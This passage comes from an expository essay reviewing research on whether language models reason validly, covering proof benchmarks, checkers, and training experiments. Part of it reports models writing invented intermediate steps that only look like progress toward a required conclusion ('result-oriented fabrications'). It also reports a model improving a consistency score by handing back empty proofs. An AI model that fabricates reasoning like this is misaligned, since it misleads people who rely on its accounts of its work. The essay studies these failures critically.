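2. The pitch is wet and the floodlights are broken. (Premise)
3. The pitch is wet. (From line 2, because "p and q" implies p)
4. The match is off. (From lines 1 and 3, by modus ponens)

If line 2 had "or" instead of "and", line 3 would no longer follow, because the pitch could be dry and the floodlights broken. With an added premise that the match is off if the floodlights are broken, the conclusion would follow, since either problem would be enough to stop the match, but line 3 would still be invalid. A grader who checked only the last line would give this proof full marks.

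A writer can prove a conditional by temporarily assuming p, deriving q, then dropping the assumption and concluding "if p then q". A proof that keeps using p after dropping it is faulty, even if p is true.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2023) was an early attempt to grade the steps in models' reasoning. Saparov and He generated small puzzles from logical rules, many about invented creatures, and checked the models' written reasoning by converting it back into logic. The GPT-3 models of the time usually took valid steps. Their main weakness was planning. When several valid steps were available, they often took one that led away from the goal.

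### A checker that looks for the first real error

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 later models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks. In some tasks the model writes a proof, and in others it checks one or restores missing parts. The problems use letters and symbols with no meaning, so beliefs and subject knowledge can't help. For most tasks, the models had to learn a small proof language from the prompt. The language has 24 inference rules, including modus ponens.

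A program checks the proofs. In its strict form, it fails a proof for any mistake, including a missing bracket. In its lenient form, it repairs small mistakes and reports the first error it cannot repair. On the easiest set of 400 problems, the repairs raised the models' scores by an average of 19 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 60 to 94 per cent. On one of these problems, Gemini had described a sound plan in English, but its formal proof failed near the start because it grouped "p and q and r" the wrong way.

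The lenient checker repairs some wrong rule choices as well as punctuation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou complain that models treat the two rules for "and" as "interchangeable magic wands". One model derived C from "A and C" by the rule for taking the left half of an "and" sentence. C is the right half, but it does follow, so the lenient checker accepts the step. The lenient scores therefore measure whether the models' conclusions follow, and the strict scores also measure whether the models can use a rule exactly as the prompt defines it.

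After the repairs, the first remaining error in a proof belongs to one of six classes.

| Class of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Syntax | An assumption followed by a comment where the reasoning should be |
| Unavailable formula | Using a statement that is not a premise, a current assumption or an earlier result |
| Malformed use of a rule | Applying modus tollens to "if B then A" and "not B" |
| Malformed assumption | Assuming a label such as "A_and_B" instead of a formula |
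| Wrong conclusion | Proving something other than what the line or the problem requires |
| Unknown name | Citing "premise-1" in a problem that has no premises |

The example of a malformed rule, which comes from xAI's Grok-4, infers "not A" from "if B then A" and "not B". This is the familiar fallacy of denying the antecedent, but a count of only the second class, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the most properly logical, would miss it.

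The first error in stronger models' proofs tended to be logical, while weaker models' proofs more often failed on form, such as syntax. The checker records only the first error in each proof, so it misses any fallacies that follow a syntax error, and the weaker models may not have made fewer logical errors overall.

### What the models could prove

The table gives lenient scores on three proof-writing tasks. The easy problems in the first column typically contain only three different letters, so a truth table with eight rows would settle them. In the hard problems, a model may infer a line from up to five earlier ones without naming a rule, and a solver checks whether it follows. The last column uses a Hilbert system, an older kind of logic without temporary assumptions. Its only rule is modus ponens, and proofs start from the premises and three templates for logical truths.

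| Proofs accepted (%) | 400 easy problems, natural deduction | 300 hard problems, free steps | 200 easy problems, Hilbert system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 72 | 71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 53 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 44 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 33 | 12 |
| o3 | 80 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 1 | 2 |

The Hilbert problems are shorter on average than those in the first column, and most of them come from the same source. Claude Opus 4.5's fall from 99 to 14 per cent must therefore be due to the form of proof rather than harder questions. Even a trivial truth such as "if A then not not A" takes work to prove in a Hilbert system. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved it in nine steps and GPT-5.2 in 25, while Opus failed to prove it.

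When the strongest models misapplied modus ponens in these proofs, they usually combined "if p then q" with a statement other than p. The same models judge short modus ponens arguments almost perfectly. The unreliable-rules hypothesis can explain the difference because the proofs also require keeping track of long formulas that are easy to confuse. The pattern hypothesis can explain it too, because Hilbert proofs are rare outside logic courses and a model will have been trained on few of them.

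The best models solved nearly all the hard problems that were long chains of conditionals, but none reached 40 per cent on those that spread a counting argument across many small formulas. In these problems, one group of formulas implies that at least half of certain items are chosen and another implies that at most half are, but no formula mentions a number. The contradiction appears only when many formulas are combined. These problems were not the largest in the set, so their size does not explain the failures.

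Gemini 3.1 Pro used an effective shortcut for problems about colouring maps of connected points. In more than a dozen of the 70 problems of this type, it worked out from the bare letters that the formulas described such a map. In one, it found four points that were all connected to one another, noted that three colours could not be enough for them, and based its proof on that. This is a kind of pattern recognition based on logical structure, and the model still had to produce a proof that the solver would accept.

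Checking proofs was easier than writing hard ones. In a set of 300 short proofs, half of them faulty, a model had to say whether each was correct and, if not, identify the first error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94 per cent and GPT-4o 23 per cent. A preference for one answer distorted some results, as it had in simpler tests. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, and Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84 per cent of them. GPT-4.1 rejected one correct proof, but in the space for describing the error it argued against its own objection and concluded that the proof was correct.

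### Steps that models write but reject

In one of the hard proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from "if A4 then A10" and A10, which is affirming the consequent. In another, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15", the same mistake as in the faulty proof about the wet pitch. Arkoudas and Batzoglou later showed each model only the step it had written and asked whether the conclusion followed. Both answered that it did not.

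They repeated this with the nine best models. From each hard proof that contained a logical error, they took one faulty step and showed it to the model that had written it. The models rejected all 928 steps. The models also rated how hard each step was to judge, from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard), and every model's average was below 2.

The right answer was always "no", but the models had to support it with counterexamples, such as A16 being true and A15 false, which a fixed habit of saying "no" can't produce.

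The result favours the unreliable-rules hypothesis. If a misleading cue in a step had caused the mistake, the models would probably have repeated it when the step appeared alone, but they did not. They were evidently able to judge the steps correctly but did not use that ability while writing the proofs.

Some doubt remains because the two tasks differ in more than length. The short question resembles a textbook exercise, and being asked whether a conclusion follows gives the model a reason to suspect that it doesn't. In the proof task, the model is given a conclusion presented as provable and has to prove it. A fairer comparison would have the model judge the step in its original place in the proof.

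In another ProofGrid task, models checked 300 longer proofs, 53 of which contained a planted error. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged all 53 and located the error in 88 per cent of them, while GPT-5.2 flagged 91 per cent and located 64 per cent. These models can therefore usually notice a bad step among many good ones. The surrounding lines alone probably do not explain why the models write such steps themselves, although planted errors, such as a conclusion with "not" added, may be easier to spot than natural ones.

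A model may also have looked up the wrong premise. In the Gemini proof, the premise just before the one it cited was "if not A4 then not A10", which together with A10 implies A4. If the model confused the two, its inference was valid and only its citation was wrong. The short question spells out the formulas, which rules out this confusion. Arkoudas and Batzoglou raise the possibility but doubt that it explains every case. Gemini also derived a contradiction from A6 and "not A7", which have different letters, and GPT-5.2 had itself named its "or" sentence "a16-or-a15".

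The errors were also concentrated in a minority of proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 made an estimated 1,659 logical errors in 91 proofs, or about 18 in each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 17 per faulty proof, and GPT-5.2 made between two and three. Some of these errors may have followed from earlier ones, because one bad line spoils the later lines that depend on it. But the concentration also suggests that many errors were more than passing slips. A model that has failed to find a route to the conclusion may fill the gap with lines that only look like progress.

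Arkoudas and Batzoglou offer an explanation based on how language models are built. An ordinary program can call a function that works in isolation from the rest of the program. In a language model, all the preceding text can influence each new step, and so may interfere with the model's ability to judge a small inference. Their experiments did not test this explanation.

### The Epistemic Stability Index

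To measure how often a model contradicts itself in this way, Arkoudas and Batzoglou define the Epistemic Stability Index (ESI):

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)

Here r is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one step the model rejects when asked about it separately. The index is 1 if no proof contains such a step and 0 if every proof does. The constant γ, set to 5, controls how heavily the index penalises small amounts of inconsistency.

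If a model writes 20 proofs and later rejects a step in four of them, r is 0.2 and the index is 1 − log 2 / log 6, or about 0.61. The share of proofs without a contradiction is 0.8, so the logarithm makes the model look less consistent.

| Model | Proofs with a step the model rejected (of 300) | Share (%) | ESI | Average difficulty rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54 | 0.27 | 1.67 |
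| GPT-5 | 160 | 53 | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41 | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38 | 0.41 | 1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30 | 0.48 | 1.73 |
| Grok-4 | 82 | 27 | 0.52 | 1.71 |
| o3 | 79 | 26 | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19 | 0.62 | 1.74 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou wrongly treat their index as a probability. They write that GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 means a nearly 40 per cent chance that one of its proofs conflicts with its separate judgements. The rate was actually 58 out of 300, or 19 per cent. They also conclude that more than half of these models contradict themselves in most of their proofs, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 do.

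A model can also score better on the index by giving up. OpenAI's o3 has a better score than Claude Opus 4.5, although it solved half as many problems. On some problems o3 returned an empty proof, once with a note that the problem was too complex, and an empty proof has no steps to reject. Admitting failure is better than inventing a step, but it isn't evidence of stable reasoning.

### Forcing a way to the conclusion

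*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that models invent steps to reach a given conclusion. The team built 900 problems backwards, starting from a conclusion and adding premises that support it through basic forms such as modus ponens and modus tollens. Each problem has between two and 19 separate routes to its conclusion, with about six steps on average. A language model then turned the formulas into stories, such as one about whether Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or an escort.

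The models had to give as many independent proofs as they could. Another language model translated each step into logical notation, and a theorem prover checked whether the step followed from the premises it cited and whether the premises used in the whole solution were enough for the conclusion. The system agreed with human experts on 98.8 per cent of steps and 95.2 per cent of whole proofs.

| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof (%) | Valid proofs among those offered (%) |
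|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning mode | 61.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 50.9 | 25.9 |

Every conclusion in the set follows from its premises. A rejected proof is therefore an invalid argument for a correct conclusion, except in the few cases where the checking system made a mistake. About three-quarters of the proofs QwQ-32B offered were of this kind. Scoring only whether the conclusion followed would have given all of them full credit.

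The models rarely misunderstood the stories. Their errors were mostly conclusions that did not follow from the cited premises, or that needed a premise the model had left out. Wu and colleagues call these errors "result-oriented fabrications". When a model has no valid chain of reasoning to the conclusion, it invents an intermediate result or skips the missing steps.

The explanation is plausible, and it would also account for why errors were concentrated in a minority of ProofGrid's proofs. But the instructions may have encouraged the behaviour, since a model asked for as many proofs as possible may add doubtful ones after finding a valid one. An experimenter could separate the two causes by asking for a single proof and including some conclusions that do not follow, to see whether the models offer proofs of those as well.

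Comparing each model with and without reasoning mode is more informative about the three hypotheses. Reasoning mode raised the share of valid proofs by 25 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models could do better than their ordinary answers suggested, although Claude still produced more invalid proofs than valid ones in reasoning mode.

### Proofs that two programs do the same thing

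Programmers increasingly use language models to rewrite software, and a rewritten program should behave like the original. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) gave five recent models 200 pairs of programs and asked them to prove that the programs in each pair behave the same way. The programs were in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols, and one language also reversed the usual meaning of conditions in "if" statements and loops. This made it harder for the models to rely on code they had seen before.

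When the models could answer in ordinary prose, each gave the correct verdict on at least 66 per cent of the program pairs. The two programs in every pair were equivalent, so the verdicts alone are weak evidence of understanding. The models differed much more in their proofs. Without feedback, the share of proofs that passed the checker ranged from 36 to 94 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest share, although it correctly predicted the output of both programs for more than 90 per cent of the pairs.

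Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged two programs equivalent, but its argument relied on a false step. Both programs draw a row of a fractal image one pixel at a time and have to reset the variables x and y to zero between pixels. The original resets them at the end of a pixel, and the rewritten version does so at the start of the next. Opus claimed that x and y have the same values in both programs every time the main loop begins. In a sample run, however, the second pass begins with x and y both at 0 in the original, but with x at 5 and y at 0 in the rewritten version, which has yet to reset them. The next step of Opus's argument described the difference in timing that makes this claim false.

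GPT-6.1 Sol also gave the right verdict on this pair but left out how the two programs are related between the resets, which a formal proof has to include. Wang and colleagues required the models to state what holds before and after each matching piece of the programs, and a checker tested whether each claim was true and whether the claims fitted together. In this format, Opus supplied a correct relation with three cases: before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last. Its finished proof had 87 steps and passed every check.

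Models could leave a claim unproved if they marked it as an assumption, which a solver or the model itself would then test. Proofs that the checker accepts can therefore differ in how much they assume. On 146 pairs where both GPT-6.1 Sol and the weaker GPT-6 Luna produced accepted proofs, the assumptions covered about 7 per cent of the program code in Sol's proofs and 77 per cent in Luna's, so Luna left most of the proving to the solver.

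Some proofs failed even though every assumption in them was true. Among GPT-6 Luna's first attempts that contained assumptions and had them all confirmed by the solver, 14.3 per cent still had a faulty link between claims. Testing each assumption separately would not have caught these errors.

The models also accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted, or 6.6 per cent. In ProofGrid the models had caught all of their faulty steps, but those steps were very simple. A claim about what a loop does to several variables takes more work to check, so a model's ability to catch its own errors seems to depend on how difficult the check is.

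Every model did better when the checker identified the failed steps and the model could revise them. The overall share of accepted proofs rose from 56.4 to 80 per cent, and the two strongest models exceeded 97 per cent. GPT-6 Luna's share rose from 40.5 to 73.5 per cent. The models could therefore repair many of their errors when told which steps had failed.

### Diagnosing faults in cloud software

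Invalid steps are harder to identify outside formal logic. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, with between 3 billion and 104 billion parameters, on diagnosing faults in cloud software, where a failure in one component can cause alarms in several others. Each model received a map of the system and a list of alerts, and had to name the faulty component and the type of fault, and explain how the problem had spread.

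This was difficult for the models. In the easier of two systems, the best model, Qwen3 32B, included the right component and fault among its first three suggestions in at most 36 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for random guessing. In the harder system, its best result was 9 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for random guessing.

To study the reasoning behind these answers, Riddell and colleagues listed 16 kinds of failure. One is the "invalid inference pattern", which covers formal and informal fallacies. Others include inventing evidence, placing a cause after its effect, settling too early on one explanation, and blaming the component that reports a problem instead of the one that caused it. They then used GPT-5 to look for these failures in 3,073 records of the models' work.

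Such a judgement can't be mechanical, because diagnosis works backwards from effects to causes. Suppose an engineer reasons that a failed database would make the website slow, that the website is slow, and that the database has therefore failed. This argument affirms the consequent. It is a fallacy if the engineer treats the conclusion as certain, but a sensible suspicion if the engineer has ruled out the other likely causes. A theorem prover would reject the argument in both cases, so the judge has to weigh the evidence as well as the form.

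Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the records that GPT-5 had marked and reported almost perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This supports the labels in general, but with 16 kinds of failure, 30 records provide little evidence of how reliably GPT-5 identifies any one kind, particularly a rare one.

The experiment also found something like a red herring in real data. The alerts came from logs, performance measurements and traces (records of the calls between components). Removing the traces usually improved the diagnoses, by up to about seven percentage points. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on them and neglected other connections, such as which programs shared a machine. Unlike the sentence about a neighbour's shampoo, these alerts were sometimes relevant, so the models' mistake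 was to give them too much weight.

### Long proofs with a computer checking every step

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs far longer or harder than anything in these tests. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* how its agents had written a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents' work exposed errors in it, most of them minor.

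Without a checker, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would write a correct 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts. With a checker that rejects each bad step at once, it would need about 1,010 tries at individual steps to finish a correct proof. A model that got only half its steps right would need about 2,000 tries, and its finished proof would be just as valid.

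## Experiments with known training data or new rules

A checker can reject a bad step, but its verdict doesn't show why the model wrote it. The step may have resembled something in the training text. Outsiders usually can't find out, because most companies keep their training data secret, and even a published collection is too large to search for everything that resembles a test question. Correct answers may also reflect training text, since a model that correctly judges a syllogism about blargs may have read thousands of exercises with made-up words.

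Researchers can get around this by training a network on data they generated themselves, or by giving a finished model a rule so odd that no text is likely to contain the answers. The networks trained for such experiments are usually small, so the results need careful interpretation. A network may be able to represent a rule but not learn it from its training, and a large model trained on more varied text may succeed where a small one fails.

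### A rule the network could represent but did not learn

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave BERT, an early Google language model, logic problems made of facts, rules and a query. In one such problem, the facts are that Alice is kind and Alice is tall. The rules are that if she is kind and tall, she is brave, and if she is brave, she is loud. The query is whether Alice is loud. The answer is "true" if the query can be proved from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise.

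Each step is a modus ponens, sometimes with two or three conditions. The problems have up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and take at most six steps to solve. The meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answers, and every sentence follows a template, so neither topic nor wording can mislead the network.

Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand to prove that it can represent the procedure. The first layer reads the problem, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions have already been proved. In the example, one layer adds "brave" and the next adds "loud". The last layer also checks the query. The network can take ten steps, and it solved every problem.

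They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on problems generated in two ways. In the "rules first" method, a program picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answer. In the "answers first" method, it first set which adjectives were true of Alice and then picked facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any problem in the set, and the correct way to solve the problems is the same for both.

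| Training problems | Test problems | No steps (% correct) | Two steps | Four steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Each network did almost perfectly on problems generated in the same way as its training data, and much worse on the others. Length alone can't explain the drop to 57.3 per cent, because the same network solved 95.5 per cent of six-step problems generated like its training data. The network in the last row did worse with two steps than with six, although we would expect a reasoner who knew modus ponens but made occasional mistakes to do worse with six.

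Training on both kinds of problem raised accuracy to at least 95.6 per cent at every length. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the answers-first method slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2 per cent.

They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This is slightly too broad for the network trained on rules-first problems, which scored above 99 per cent on both kinds of problem when they needed no more than two steps. That network had learned something that worked on short problems, but not the general procedure that the hand-built network follows.

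### The number of rules as a clue

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to "statistical features", measurements of a problem that correlate strongly with its answer, such as the number of rules. If the query about Alice were "Is Alice quiet?", the answer would be "false" because no rule leads to "quiet". Adding the rule "if loud, quiet" would change the answer to "true", but no extra rule could turn a "true" into a "false". Problems with many rules therefore tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9 per cent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80.

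A network could therefore do well on the longer lists by counting rules and ignoring their content. The ruler in the skin-cancer photographs was an accident of data collection, but this cue follows from logic, and some version of it will appear in almost any set of such problems. Its strength depends on how the problems were generated, though, so a network that relies on it will do worse on a set generated differently.

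To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, the researchers built a balanced training set in which that number, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. On six-step problems, the original network scored 95.5 per cent on the ordinary set but 88.3 on the balanced one, so it had been using the cue. A network trained on the balanced set scored 68.1 per cent on six-step answers-first problems, compared with 57.3 for the original.

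Removing one cue therefore helped, but removing them all is impractical. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", an experimenter who wants to balance them without shrinking the set must generate about

0.5 / (1 − p)

times as many problems. For problems with 15 facts and a certain average rule length, p is 0.975, so the experimenter needs 20 times as many. Specifying 58 rules as well raises p to 0.991 and the multiple to about 56.

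Zhang and colleagues say that their result extends to other neural models, but their experiments show only what one kind of training produced in one small network, which had to answer without writing any steps.

### New combinations of familiar operations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained networks that did write out their steps (a "chain of thought"). The networks learned two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem required two operations in a row, and the network wrote the intermediate string before its answer.

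The networks scored 100 per cent on combinations they had seen in training. The table shows what happened with new ones.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Steps right (%) | Answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |

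According to Zhao and colleagues, the networks copied the most similar combination from training. A network that did this with ABCD in the first row would shift it correctly to BCDA, then rotate instead of shifting again. In the last row, copying the familiar order gives the wrong written steps but the right answer, because ABCD becomes OPQN whether it is rotated or shifted first. When the researchers used a third operation for which the order does matter, a network that had learned one order got both the steps and the answers wrong in the other.

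When trained only on four-letter strings, the networks also failed completely on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the range of the training data.

The training data may partly explain the results in the first two rows. When a problem in the first row's training data began with a shift, the next operation was always a rotation. The data therefore fitted the rule "after a shift, rotate" as well as the intended rule, and the network could fit them without using the second instruction. Adding examples of the new combination, at a share of about 0.015 per cent, was enough for the networks to learn it quickly. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that similar patterns in the training data matter. It could also mean that the networks already had the parts they needed.

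The paper supports its conclusion with a theorem, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + sampling error

Here B is the largest error the measure allows, and Δ is the distance between the training and test data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not imply that errors must rise with distance. When the test contains only new combinations, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so any network satisfies it. The evidence for the conclusion therefore has to come from the experiments.

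### Objections about size

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a network with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models, which became practical only once models were far larger. He also argues that the letter puzzles require computation, not reasoning, because solvers never have to choose between approaches or have a reason to backtrack. Finally, he complains that the paper does not compare the networks with people, who also do badly outside their field.

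In their revised paper, Zhao and colleagues trained networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and further trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Larger models learned the training problems faster but failed on new kinds of problem in much the same way as smaller ones.

This weakens the objection without removing it. The networks built from scratch, whatever their size, were trained only on letter puzzles. The two ready-made models had already been trained on a wide range of text, but narrow further training can make a model worse at things it could do before. Neither test shows how a large model behaves when someone simply explains the two operations to it.

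Goedecke's distinction between computation and reasoning matters less here, because applying modus ponens is also a fixed procedure, and our question is whether models follow such procedures in new cases. The networks were not compared with people, but a comparison is unlikely to make them look better, since anyone who can shift a string once can presumably do it twice.

### Worked examples with bad logic

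*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* reported that one worked example with reasoning could greatly change a model's score on modus tollens. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that models still did surprisingly well when the reasoning in such examples was invalid. Wording that was incoherent or irrelevant to the question lowered scores more than invalid reasoning did. If models made their inferences through the written steps, invalid steps should have hurt their performance.

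Critics replied that the tests were few and easy. So in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) used 23 tasks chosen because earlier models had done poorly on them. They gave Codex three solved examples per task and varied whether the examples contained valid reasoning, invalid reasoning or only the answers. One invalid example reduced "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English forbids multiple negatives. All the invalid examples still ended with the right answer.

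Examples with valid reasoning gave the best average score, those with invalid reasoning scored slightly lower, and both beat examples without reasoning. The researchers also found errors in at least three of the supposedly valid prompts from earlier work. One of them gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123, which was the right answer to the original problem, although the correct product is 183.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that valid logic in the examples is not the main reason such prompts help. Their evidence comes from a single early model and concerns the examples, not the steps the model then wrote. A model could copy only the layout of a bad example and still reason soundly. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* supports this possibility, since models' reasoning looked much the same after invalid examples as after valid ones.

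### Training on wrong steps

Training is a harder test than prompting because the network learns to produce the bad steps itself. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained networks to find routes through mazes. Some learned only from the solutions. Others also learned to write a standard search program's record before each solution. A third group learned from records in which each maze was paired with the search record of a different maze.

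The networks trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, but they found routes at least as well as those trained on correct records and much better than those trained on solutions alone. A record unrelated to the maze can't contain the inference that solves it, so the network must have worked out the route in its internal layers. Writing the record may have helped by giving the network more computation before it had to answer.

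Results with questions in ordinary language are less consistent. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared further training with correct steps, incorrect steps and no steps on three sets of questions. Training with incorrect steps gave the most accurate answers on one set, correct steps on another, and no steps on the third. In one experiment, only 2.5 per cent of the outputs had both a correct answer and correct steps.

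The networks in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) learned school arithmetic only from valid solutions, but still wrote some invalid steps. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5 per cent of their correct answers came with invalid steps, compared with 31.6 per cent on problems with 23 operations. Doubling the amount of training did not change the pattern.

In the same paper, the networks' apparent skill at ignoring red herrings depended on which solutions they had been trained on. When the training solutions contained no unnecessary calculations, 99.9 per cent of the networks' own solutions were free of them. When every training solution included some, only 40 per cent were. Earlier researchers had noticed that such networks calculated only the quantities a problem needed, and took this as evidence that they could tell what was relevant, but the training solutions had contained no unnecessary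 calculations.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues from findings like these that written steps are not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. The maze experiment shows that they can be unreliable, but small networks trained on mazes are weak evidence about large models working through long proofs, which may need more steps than a model can carry out internally.

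In testing the three hypotheses, researchers cannot prove from a step's validity alone whether the model's answer depended on a rule or a fallacy. This matters less in line-by-line proof tests, because the proof itself is the answer.

A more complete experiment, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), varies wrong steps and wrong answers separately. It uses six kinds of error, such as leaving out a division by two. The errors appear early or late in the solution and affect between 10 and 100 per cent of the training data. They are paired with either wrong or right answers, and a further condition pairs correct steps with wrong answers. Including one clean version for comparison, the experiment trains 361 models. According to the title, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards a model for good results) can restore the lost reasoning.

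### Languages that nobody has spoken

Researchers can test large models without knowing their training data by inventing a new rule. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode. They gave the models no examples of correct output and ran every task 50 times on each. "Stochastic parrot" is a well-known label for a language model. The researchers tested a strong version of the idea, which is that simple statistics about which words occur together can explain everything such a model writes.

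In the first set of tasks, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. One version asked for a story in a language built from those pairs, and another asked for an ordinary English story. If models only repeated the prompt, both stories would contain many rare pairs. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 57 per cent of all letter pairs in the invented language and 0.2 per cent in English. Four of the five models showed a clear difference, the exception being Llama, the only base model. But merely seeing the list made every model use more rare pairs, so none followed the instruction perfectly.

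In the second set, models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When the prompt also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, all five models chose less similar verbs, even though neighbouring verbs in ordinary text tend to be related.

The most demanding tasks required translation between two invented languages. In one task, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz meant past, present and future in the first language, but future, past and present in the second. Copying an ending therefore gave the wrong tense. The task had about 15 such requirements, and some outputs matched the answer key exactly.

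A harder translation had about 17 requirements, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some outputs are hard to explain by superficial word statistics, not that the models can reason in general. The exact translations are good evidence for this claim. In the easier task, scoring higher than random strings is weaker evidence, because a model could do so by copying pieces of the prompt. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated passages. This search is less informative about GPT-4o and Qwen3, whose training data are not public.

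Like Wang and Shi's results with nonsense words, these results count against the idea that models only reproduce familiar wording, but models may still rely on something more abstract, such as familiarity with translation puzzles. Familiar forms still mattered, since scores fell sharply when the symbols became stranger, although the number of requirements hardly changed. On the hard translation, Qwen3 scored no higher than GPT-4o with its reasoning mode off but did much better with it on, as the unreliable-rules hypothesis predicts.

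However, stating a rule does not always help. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026), models changed their answers when the researchers replaced problems with logically equivalent ones. Explaining the replacement rules in the prompt, in words and formulas, produced small and inconsistent gains. Some of the rewritten problems may have been harder than the originals.

### Does training on logic carry over to new forms?

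BERT learned shortcuts from solved logic problems. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used this method to train Qwen3-4B on computer-generated logic problems, then tested the model on two sets of puzzles from other sources.

| Training | Logical deduction (% correct) | Zebra puzzles (% correct) |
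|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 84.6 | 64.7 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 93.4 | 75.1 |
| Rewards for the right format only | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Random rewards | 84.0 | 61.5 |
| Imitation of solutions | 35.9 | 4.1 |

The controls with random and format-only rewards show that the gains came from rewarding correct answers, not from extra practice. The collapse after imitation is harder to interpret, because a score of 4.1 per cent on multiple-choice questions is so low that the model may have stopped giving answers in a usable form.

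Rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that its reasoning steps are valid. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces PROOF-R1, a training method that also rewards individual steps. A solver checks whether each step's conclusion follows from the lines that step cites. A badly formed step earns 0, a well-formed but invalid step earns 0.1, and a valid step that names the wrong rule or makes no progress earns 0.3. A step that passes every check earns 1. The reward for a correct final answer goes only to the steps that the answer depends on.

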